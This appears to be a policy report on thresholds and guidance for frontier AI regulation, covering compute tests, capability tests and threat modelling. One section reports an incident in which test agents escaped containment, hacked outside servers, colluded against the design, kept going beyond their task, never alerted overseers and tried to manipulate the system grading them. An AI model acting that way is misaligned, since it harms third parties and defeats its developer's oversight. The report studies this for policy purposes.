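| | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3 70B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Executive Order 14110: tens of billions of parameters | Large enough | Large enough | Large enough |
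| Executive Order 14110: reporting above 10^26 | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk presumed above 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| California, New York and Illinois: above 10^26 | No | No | No |

All three are large enough to meet the size requirement in the executive order's definition, but they would also have needed dangerous abilities to qualify. None comes near the American compute thresholds. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need to use about 1.1 trillion parameters for each token to exceed 10^26 operations.

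The EU's presumption applies only to Llama 3.1 405B, which is probably not the most capable of the three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Kimi K2 scored about 75% and Llama 3.1 405B about 51%, although Meta used nearly 13 times as much compute. Kimi K2 came out a year later, and its developer got much more capability from each operation.

President Biden set a much lower compute threshold for models trained on biological sequence data. Evo 2, the DNA model described in the previous section, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens. That comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, 22 times the threshold.

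### Why legislators chose compute

Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need, because it has to reserve and pay for the chips. It can therefore find out early whether a law applies and prepare for it. Calculating the compute takes minutes, while testing a model for dangerous abilities can take specialists weeks.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. A cluster at the executive order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second could in theory reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a month is more realistic. A cluster of that size needs around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and over 100 megawatts of electricity, so chip suppliers, cloud companies and power companies would notice it.

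Outsiders can check a developer's compute figure using the chip time spent on training. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million chip-hours on H100s. Each H100 can in theory perform nearly 10^15 operations per second, and large training runs often achieve around 40% of that. Together, these figures give about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, reasonably close to the 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula. The check works less well for closed models, whose developers rarely publish chip-hours or model size. Outside estimates for those models can be wrong by a factor of two or more, so they may not settle whether a model near the threshold is covered.

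Parameter counts are a poorer guide. They don't reflect the amount of training data, and a developer can often make a small model as capable as an older, larger one by training it for longer. They also mean something different for a mixture-of-experts model than for a model that uses all its parameters at once. The "tens of billions" threshold is also vague, since it could start at 10 billion or 20 billion. A model just below the threshold would fall outside the definition even if it could help someone make a weapon.

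SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider how far in advance developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three criteria, so the department will probably not recommend dropping it. The legislature would still have to pass a new law to make any change. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

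### How a fixed line goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden set that threshold, with about 4 × 10^24 by December 2026, close to what Kimi K2 used. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months per halving, but even at 14 months the figure would fall to about 1.5 × 10^25.

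Cheaper chips and larger clusters are bringing more models above the threshold of 10^26 training operations. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a July 2026 alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reported that only a handful of models exceeded it and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the best models of their time.

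This problem arose sooner in the EU, where the threshold is lower. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so, though tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months.

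A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models should rise as training runs grow, but one meant to cover models that could help someone cause a disaster should fall as training becomes more efficient. A model that can help with a biological weapon in 2027 will be just as able to do so in 2030, even though newer models may be far more capable. It might add less risk by then, because attackers would have other models to choose from and defences might have improved, but neither change would make it harmless.

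Current laws lean towards covering the most advanced models. California's Department of Technology has to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier", and the EU compares models with the most advanced ones. But the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier or from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state might then need another law.

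### Abilities that the count misses

Training compute does not include the computation a model uses to answer questions. Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter in use, so a model with 32 billion parameters in use would need about 3 × 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first worked through the problem for 50,000 tokens, it would need about 100 times as many. This extra computation can greatly improve the answers. OpenAI showed in 2024 that its o1 model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily with the computation spent on each problem. Users can also run a model many times and keep the best result. A developer could therefore sell a more capable service without increasing the amount of compute that counts under the law.

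Reinforcement learning blurs the boundary between training and use, because the model has to generate many attempts during training. Some of these attempts may have no effect on the finished model. The formula C ≈ 6ND was not designed for this, so developers who rely on it for all of training may report too low a figure. The laws in California, New York and Illinois include reinforcement learning in the count but don't specify how to treat discarded attempts. The EU explicitly counts a related use of computation, the generation of synthetic training data.

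Fine-tuning can change what a model will do with very little compute. In the experiments on protein models described in the previous section, further training restored most of a missing ability with less than half a percent of the original compute. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The EU generally treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. Both thresholds are too high to cover someone who uses a small amount of compute to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

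SB 53 is less clear about fine-tuning by other companies. Suppose a small firm downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds a few days of its own training. The model is still above the threshold, because the count includes the original training run. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross that threshold when training a model, and the small firm has used a tiny fraction of it. So the firm is probably not covered, though a court could read the two definitions differently.

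Distillation leaves a similar gap. A developer that trains a model on a stronger model's outputs can give it some of the stronger model's abilities without the computation originally needed to produce them. New York's original law addressed distillation directly, but none of the three state laws now contains a test for it. Removing New York's test made the laws more uniform but left out some capable models that were cheap to produce.

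### Tests based on money

Legislators can use a compute threshold to identify models that might be dangerous and a revenue threshold to identify companies that can afford to comply. A university laboratory or small start-up would struggle to pay for assessments and reports that a large company can easily manage. California's legislators first set the revenue threshold for SB 53 at $100 million, then raised it to $500 million after opposition. They also dropped provisions on foundation models below the compute threshold.

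Revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would have only the basic duties, even if it trained the world's most capable model. Counting affiliates' revenue does help, because it stops a large company from avoiding the fuller duties by moving its research into a small subsidiary.

Some bills have used the cost of training as a test. SB 1047 required both 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices. The two thresholds were close together when legislators wrote them. An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. If the price fell below about $1.40 an hour, the law would no longer cover a model trained with 10^26 operations, even though the model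 would be just as capable. This is a good reason to avoid cost tests, at least for individual models.

Two federal proposals from 2026 also combine compute thresholds with financial ones. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, keeps the 10^26 threshold but would exclude any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, even from the basic duties, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representative Jay Obernolte's later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adds a test for spending on AI development. A developer would count as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and as "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

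A spending test is harder to get around than a training-compute test because it also counts experiments, security work and evaluation. But this bill uses it only to narrow the group of companies that have already passed 10^26 operations, so a company with a distilled model below that threshold would still not be covered.

The bill also allows the Commerce Department to raise the thresholds but never to lower them, even though the department would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If a new training method made dangerous models possible at 10^25 operations, officials would have no power to extend the law to those models. Under the three state laws, legislatures can move the threshold in either direction. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of companies among the early decisions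 that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

### Testing capability directly

An alternative is to cover a model if tests show that it can do something dangerous. This would close most of the gaps above, because a test of the finished model reflects the effects of better algorithms, fine-tuning and distillation. Testers can also allow for extra computation at the time of use. This approach would cover small models with dangerous abilities and exclude large, harmless ones.

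The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary federal review scheme that addresses cyberattacks. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the government uses a classified test to determine which models count as "covered frontier models" in the scheme.

The main drawback of capability tests is that no one can run them until the model exists. The first three objectives of NIST AI 800-1 cover identifying threats, planning safeguards and protecting the weights, and a developer should start on all of them before or during training. If coverage depended on a test of the finished model, the law could not require any of this work in time. For example, someone might steal the weights before the developer learned that it should have protected them.

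Capability tests also create a circular problem for small developers, who would have to assess their models for weapons risks to find out whether they are required to do so. Thousands of companies and individuals modify foundation models, and few of them have the specialists to run such an assessment. The result can also depend on how hard the testers try, and the prospect of legal duties would give developers another reason to test less thoroughly.

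Compute and capability tests therefore work better in sequence. Compute can show early which developers need to prepare and run tests, and the results can then determine which safeguards a model needs. SB 53 already works roughly like this. Its 10^26 compute threshold and its revenue threshold determine which companies must write a safety framework, and each framework must define the capability thresholds the company uses to recognise a catastrophic risk.

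That sequence still misses a dangerous model trained with little compute. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission could designate a model like Kimi K2 if the model's abilities matched those of the most advanced models, but only after somebody had tested it and brought the results to the Commission's attention.

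## How guidance is framed and which risks it addresses

Two rules that cover the same model can require different things of its developer. One may describe good working methods, while another sets a result the developer must reach. They may also address different risks, such as terrorism, discrimination, or an AI system doing harm that nobody asked for.

### Four ways of writing guidance

To see the differences more clearly, suppose a company is training a model that might help someone with little scientific background make a biological weapon.

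NIST AI 800-1 lists good practices under seven objectives. A company following it would write threat profiles before training, test the model's biological abilities, have a red team attack the safeguards, and keep records of the work. An outsider with access to the records can easily check whether the company did these things. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested that the company record its threat profiles, how it chose them and judged that they covered enough, and how it will update them. The quality of the profiles is much harder to check. Many of the recommendations also begin with "consider", so a company that considers a measure and decides against it has still followed the guidance.

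NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the general guide from 2023, describes a cycle in which an organisation assigns responsibility for risk ("govern"), works out where a system will operate and what could go wrong ("map"), assesses those risks ("measure") and decides what to do about them ("manage"). It repeats these steps as the system or its uses change. The cycle's main strength is that it suits a hiring tool as well as a chatbot. An auditor can check that someone is in charge and that the company keeps an up-to-date record of risks. The framework advises organisations to stop developing a system if its risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves which risks are unacceptable, so the company in the example could record that its model might help a terrorist, judge the risk tolerable and carry on.

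Guidance can also require an outcome and leave the method open. In aviation, manufacturers have to show that any failure likely to destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach to models with systemic risk. According to the copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, companies that sign the Code commit to measures that ensure the systemic risks from their models "are acceptable". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer has to keep assessing and reducing its model's risks until all the risks it has identified reach an acceptable level.

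However, the Code sets no numerical limit comparable to once in a billion hours. Each developer writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. A numerical limit would probably mean little at present, because nobody has data on AI-assisted biological attacks comparable to engineers' counts of how often engine parts fail.

Many AI companies' own frameworks take the form "if a model can do X, then protect it by Y". Anthropic published an early one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with a basic technical background to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore released the model with the stricter safeguards and security that its policy prescribed for that case. The company had decided on this response in advance, before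 a finished product and a launch date made caution harder.

Rules of this kind are the easiest to check, since an outsider mainly needs the test result and evidence that the protections are in place. But the developer still chooses the abilities, the protections and the test, and may leave out an ability that turns out to matter.

California's SB 53 makes part of this approach compulsory for large developers but doesn't specify the capability thresholds or the protections. According to the legal text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company must publish a framework describing how it sets its own thresholds and how it applies protections when a model reaches them, and must then follow that framework. It may change the framework but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state can therefore penalise a company for violating its framework but has little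 power to make it strengthen a weak one.

Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, the government decides which models qualify for early review, using the classified test of hacking ability mentioned in the previous section. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government has 30 days to examine a qualifying model before its developer shares it with other trusted partners. Because the test is secret, outsiders can't judge whether officials have set the threshold sensibly.

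All of these texts leave it to someone other than their author, usually the developer, to decide how much risk is too much. A regulator that wanted to make that decision could most easily start from the "if X, then Y" form and set the thresholds itself. Weapons would be a good place to begin, because governments know more about them than AI companies do.

### The harms each text covers

| | Harms named | Must someone intend the harm? | How serious the harm must be |
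|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sexual abuse imagery | Yes | A serious risk to security or public safety |
| NIST's generative AI companion to its Risk Management Framework | Twelve risks, including weapons information, false statements, bias and loss of privacy | No | No minimum |
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; others that the developer identifies | No | Large-scale |
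| California SB 53 | Expert-level help with weapons; cyberattacks and some other crimes by an unsupervised model; evading control | No | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Executive Order 14409 | Mainly cyberattacks | Not specified | Depends on a classified benchmark |

NIST AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse, including misuse that is not catastrophic. The U.S. AI Safety Institute included sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent, and described both as current harms. The document gives developers much less help with these than with weapons or hacking, each of which has a long appendix. The institute noted that testing a model by imitating a real offender, for instance by generating intimate images without consent, may be unethical, and making sexual images of children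 is generally a crime whatever the purpose.

California's SB 53 and NIST AI 800-1 may differ more on cyberattacks than they appear to in the table. NIST's guidance applies when a person sets out to do harm with a model, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk applies when the model carries out the attack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal used a model as an assistant and directed each step of an attack on a power grid, NIST's guidance would cover it, but SB 53's definition might not. An attack that a model launched without instructions from anyone would fall under SB 53's definition but might not fall under NIST's guidance. Both apply when someone starts an attack and leaves the model to carry it out unsupervised.

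SB 53 also excludes from catastrophic risk any information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. Information available only from another company's chatbot still counts.

In the EU Code, "harmful manipulation" means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions, through methods such as deception and personalised targeting. It is the only one of the Code's four named risks without a close counterpart in the American texts on catastrophic harm. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the Code's drafters changed their minds about which risks to list, and early drafts listed infringements of fundamental rights.

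The final Code still includes fundamental rights among the wider types of risk in an appendix, along with public health, safety, public security and the well-being of society. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, gives major accidents and harm to democratic processes as examples of what developers should look for. Developers must always assess the four named risks, but for the others they first decide whether their model poses them. This gives a company some room to avoid studying its model's effect on elections, for example, by concluding that there is none.

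US federal policy has moved towards a shorter list of risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order named weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control. The Congressional Research Service sees "an apparent shift in focus" from AI safety to AI security in President Trump's order. Under that order, a model qualifies for review based on its cyber abilities, so one that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

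### What commenters asked NIST to change

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil liberties, accepted NIST's narrow scope in its comments on the second draft. It pointed out that the guidance does not help developers prevent bias, unlawful discrimination or accidental harm, but it thought that covering every risk in one document would be impractical. It accepted the omission on the condition that developers not treat it as a reason to neglect those risks, and noted that much of the advice would help with them anyway. A developer that plans early, tests before release and watches for problems afterwards is better placed to find discrimination as well as weapons risks.

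The group asked for three changes:

- NIST should tell developers to use independent experts, because employees have an interest in the result of a risk assessment. Some of these experts should be social scientists, who may know more than engineers do about how people make and spread abusive images or how a criminal is likely to behave.
- NIST should explain what each recommended record is for. Companies that don't know who will read a document tend to write something too vague to be useful, and a record for internal use needs a different form from one for the public.
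- NIST should say more about privacy. People type very sensitive things into chatbots, so developers should look for misuse with methods that show them only anonymous, combined data and should not read conversations indiscriminately.

The main weakness of a list of practices is that it is hard to check from outside, and the first two requests would make this easier. The third could conflict with catching misuse, since combined data may show that a kind of request is becoming more common without showing who is making it.

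The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body, commented on the first draft and was mainly worried that NIST would ask too much of companies. It said that nobody yet knew how to measure some misuse risks well, and that NIST should give technical guidance where it could and label the other practices "aspirational". Otherwise, it warned, unrealistic expectations might hold back innovation or expose companies to undue legal risk. This concern is reasonable even for voluntary guidance, because a court or regulator might later treat a published practice as the normal standard of care. SIIA also wanted different advice for open and closed models, a role for companies other than the developer, and consistent safety standards across countries.

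The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), shared the concern about open and closed models. It asked for the distinction between predictable and context-dependent risks discussed in the second section, and for a way to report misuse after release. It also asked NIST to address systems of several AI agents, where misuse of one could spread to others.

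NIST met some of these requests in the second draft by including advice for open-weight developers and other groups. It didn't label any practices "aspirational", although it conceded in general terms that some objectives may be hard to achieve. The Center for Democracy & Technology called the new draft "a marked improvement".

### Severe harms and present harms

Supporters of limiting this kind of guidance to a few severe harms argue that an attack that kills thousands of people is irreversible, unlike fraud losses, which a bank can sometimes refund. They also argue that laws already cover fraud and discrimination, and that the authorities enforcing those laws know the subject. Weapons specialists can test a model before release, whereas much of the bias in hiring depends on how an employer uses the model. A long list of risks might also spread a company's few evaluators too thinly. California's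 legislators made a similar choice in SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as focused on catastrophic risk rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

Those who favour a wider scope point out that fraud, discrimination and sexual deepfakes already have large numbers of known victims, while the case for worrying about AI-assisted biological weapons rests mostly on tests and forecasts. They also object to measuring seriousness by the damage from a single incident. Suppose criminals use a model to write scam messages and take $5,000 each from 400,000 people. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold in California's SB 53, but the law would probably not count it because each theft is a separate, small crime. SB 53 covers theft by false pretence only if the model acts without meaningful supervision and one incident causes enough damage.

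Severe harms are not always easy to test for, though people often argue as if severity and testability went together. Some present harms are fairly easy to test for. For example, researchers can give a model job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name and compare its ratings. Loss of control is the clearest example of a severe harm that is hard to test for, because it depends on what a model does when nobody has told it to do anything wrong. If testability were the main reason for choosing risks, there would be a stronger case for including some forms of bias than for including loss of control.

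Severity is a better reason for a short list, as is the second section's argument that only the initial developer can take certain precautions. Bias and fraud still need attention, but they don't have to be in the same document as biological weapons. NIST seems to be taking this approach. Its list of recent publications includes separate documents on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring after deployment, and a new draft on measuring uplift. The drawback of separate documents is that they can leave a risk uncovered.

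### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in an environment isolated from the internet and turned off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models, working as large numbers of agents, got around the isolation and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

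*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, during the intrusion, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

No criminal was involved, and nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack. The company described the models' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI staff had missed chances to stop it. Sabin reports that an internal team saw agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission about a month before a security alert on 27 June. Staff who looked into that alert decided the test could continue.

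OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They describe their six days of work on the company's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents coordinated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

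The agents often acknowledged in their messages that hacking real companies was outside their task, but most carried on. Of about 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra told Axios she was surprised that, after finding the answers to the test, the agents kept working together to understand and manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them cheating.

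OpenAI found part of a possible explanation in its own training. Sabin reports that, in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some received rewards after doing so, which would have reinforced the behavior.

The findings about what the agents did are firmer than those about why they did it. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to review, plus 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. One of those agents had taken part in the hack. The investigators do not think it deceived them but cannot confirm this. They also concentrated on one week, 7 to 13 July, although the first signs of trouble dated from May.

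Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. In May, before the break-in, METR published a report on agents inside four AI companies. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents tried to hide what they had done.

NIST AI 800-1 deals poorly with an incident of this kind. A threat profile starts with the person or group who might misuse the model, and this incident involved no such person or group. The guidance also recommends testing a model at its best possible performance and considering tests without safeguards, which is close to what OpenAI was doing. The summary of Objective 4 mentions avoiding harm from measuring dangerous activities, but neither of the objective's two practices covers containing the model during a test.

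A defender of the misuse-only approach could reply that a model able to break into a company for a criminal could also do so on its own, so a developer that tested for the first danger would at least know about the second. Some of the protections also apply to both dangers. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

This reply is right about ability, but the guidance ties most safeguards to deployment, and OpenAI had not deployed the model that did most of the damage. Tests of what a model can do on request also don't show what it will do without being asked. Cotra called relying only on a secure test environment a "losing battle", because later models will be better at finding ways out. She wants developers to train models that aren't motivated to cheat, and she wants minimum standards that apply to everyone. None of the capability thresholds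 described above would measure whether a model is motivated to cheat.

The other texts do somewhat better, but each has a gap. The EU Code names loss of control as one of its four risks, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the EU's rules may not cover the internal research model, presumably because they apply mainly to models on the market. SB 53 explicitly covers the internal use of models, including cases where a model gets around its developer's oversight. However, the break-in fell far short of the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the developer's duty to manage catastrophic risk would depend on whether something much worse was foreseeable. Executive Order 14409 covers the relevant ability, but its review takes place when a developer is preparing to share a model with others.

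US agencies have begun to publish guidance on incidents in which AI agents take significant harmful or unauthorised actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. A NIST report the following month, announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), considers misuse, malfunction and unintended actions together. That makes sense for incident response, because the staff who first notice an intrusion may not know whether a person is behind it.

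## Describing threats and estimating the added risk

Before training starts, a developer following Objective 1 of NIST AI 800-1 forecasts the planned model's abilities, writes threat profiles and estimates the risk from each threat. Deciding what to compare the model with is the hardest part, because attackers already have search engines, textbooks and other companies' models.

### Forecasting abilities from proxy models

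The developer starts with proxy models, which are already in use and probably have similar abilities to the planned model. A company planning a new chatbot would normally look at its current one and its competitors' best. It would gather evidence on how often people misuse these models, how much they help with potentially harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. It would then estimate how far the new model will go beyond the existing ones.

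The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended starting with proxies that many people use and study, since there is more evidence about them. If a weaker model already presents a misuse risk, a stronger one probably will too, and the developer should make measuring that risk a priority. Developers can also let experts experiment with partly trained versions of the model. If a forecast is uncertain and the model might need stronger protection, the institute suggested testing more often during training and planning extra safeguards.

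This works best for a company that is catching up, because another developer has already released a comparable model. The developer of the most capable model has no close proxy and must extrapolate, which experts have done badly. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

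### Writing a threat profile

In a threat profile, the developer lists the tasks that lead from a particular attacker to a particular harm, and marks those the model would help with. "Hackers could use it" is not a threat profile, because it doesn't tell anyone what to test. The same ability may also need several profiles. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gave the example of finding software flaws automatically, which a criminal organisation and a government might use in different ways. Two invented profiles show how much this can change the testing:

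| | Criminal gang | Foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Ransom payments from medium-sized companies | Hidden access to a power grid |
| Existing resources | A few programmers and some bought hacking tools | Many specialists and a stock of secret software flaws |
| Where a model might help | Attacking many companies at once | Finding flaws in unusual industrial software |
| Harm | Many moderate losses | A blackout during a conflict |
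| What to test | Can the model cheaply break into poorly defended networks? | Can it find flaws that specialists have missed? |

A cheap and fairly good model might transform the gang's business and be useless to the intelligence service.

In its chemical and biological appendix, the institute distinguished states from three kinds of non-state attacker. States often have expert scientists and specialised facilities. The non-state attackers are organised violent groups with some funding, individuals with a doctorate or similar experience in a relevant field, and lone actors or small groups with little expertise. Developers can compare attackers by scientific experience, available time, access to materials, and skill at using AI, including getting around safeguards.

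The institute also described three kinds of barrier. Technical barriers are mostly gaps in knowledge and skill. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and struggle to explain it, so it is unclear how much a chatbot can teach. Operational barriers include the need for money, staff, premises and equipment, as well as suppliers who screen their customers. A model can help with planning but can't provide a laboratory. Motivational barriers include never having considered such a weapon, expecting it to be too difficult, and being afraid of getting caught.

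Developers could easily overlook an attacker's motivation, because tests of scientific knowledge don't measure it. The institute warned that a model's help could make a complex process seem more manageable and reduce the need for collaborators. Someone who works alone also has fewer people who might object or call the police.

Detailed profiles require scarce expertise, and the institute considered them necessary mainly for models that might give attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere. Developers of other models can usually rely on a comparison with proxy models. The institute also expected government agencies to supply some of the profiles.

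The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the profiles to give more weight to accidents. It argued that the vast majority of users mean well, so a significant share of the harm will probably come from mistakes, such as following a model's laboratory instructions without realising they involve a harmful substance. The appendix mentions unintentional harm in one sentence, even though the guidance as a whole excludes accidents.

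### Likelihood, impact and marginal risk

The developer can estimate the likelihood and impact for each threat profile in numbers or words, and the institute recommends considering both. The estimate should take into account how many people might want to carry out the threat, what barriers they already face and how well prepared society is. The institute also suggests keeping a record that compares past predictions with what happened after the proxy models came out. This is one of the most useful records in the guidance, because without it nobody can tell whether a company's risk assessments are any good.

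Marginal risk can be written as a short calculation. For one kind of attacker, the expected harm over a year is roughly:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The developer estimates this twice, for a world with the model and a world without it. Marginal risk is the difference, added up over every kind of attacker:

marginal risk = Σ (expected harm with the model − expected harm without it)

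A model can increase any of the four terms. It can also reduce them, for instance by helping companies fix software flaws before criminals find them, so marginal risk can be negative.

### An invented example

Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and an unskilled attacker's chances at them are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. These numbers are invented and do not describe any real weapon. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is:

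0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.006, or 0.6%

Now suppose a model doubles the chances at the second and third steps:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.024, or 2.4%

The model makes success four times as likely, raising its probability by 1.8 percentage points, from 0.6% to 2.4%. If ten such people each tried once, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.06 to 0.24. If the model also encouraged another ten people to try once each, the expected number would be 0.48, eight times the original figure.

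The added risk is much smaller if a step the model doesn't help with is nearly impossible. If the chance of success at the fourth step is 0.001 instead of 0.3, the overall chance rises from 0.002% to 0.008%. That is still a fourfold increase, but it adds only 0.006 percentage points, 300 times less than before. A report that a model makes attackers "four times as likely to succeed" therefore means little without the starting figure. A model can also become more dangerous after its release if someone finds an easier way through the fourth step.

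Skilled attackers show the opposite pattern. Someone with a 0.9 chance of completing each step succeeds 59% of the time, and a model that made the second and third steps certain would raise this to 73%. That makes success only about 1.2 times as likely but adds 14 percentage points, nearly eight times what the model added for the novice. The U.S. AI Safety Institute reasoned that a model makes less difference to attackers who would probably succeed anyway. This is true of the ratio, but not always of the difference, which is what the formula uses. Novices may still account for most of the added risk because there are so many more of them.

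Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also understate the risk. Steps are rarely independent, since a person skilled enough to complete one is more likely to complete the next. Attackers may also be able to retry a failed step, and three independent tries raise a 0.2 chance of success to almost 0.5.

### Why supporters of open models favour the idea

Other industries used marginal risk before AI developers did. In the debate over AI, the main argument for it came from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed that anyone who claims open-weight models are dangerous should work through six steps:

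1. Describe the threat, including the attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They concluded that these six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

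They also tried the method on two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because hackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged it to be considerable. People had long made these with Photoshop, but an open image model can be adapted to a particular person, needs little skill and may run on a phone. The finding on software flaws now looks doubtful, because it assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, and OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company without being asked.

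Supporters of open models have good reason to like this approach. If the same information is on Wikipedia, or if users can easily get past a closed model's safeguards, an open model adds little risk. The comparison also puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a release. Some of the paper's authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, though the lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, also presents the six steps.

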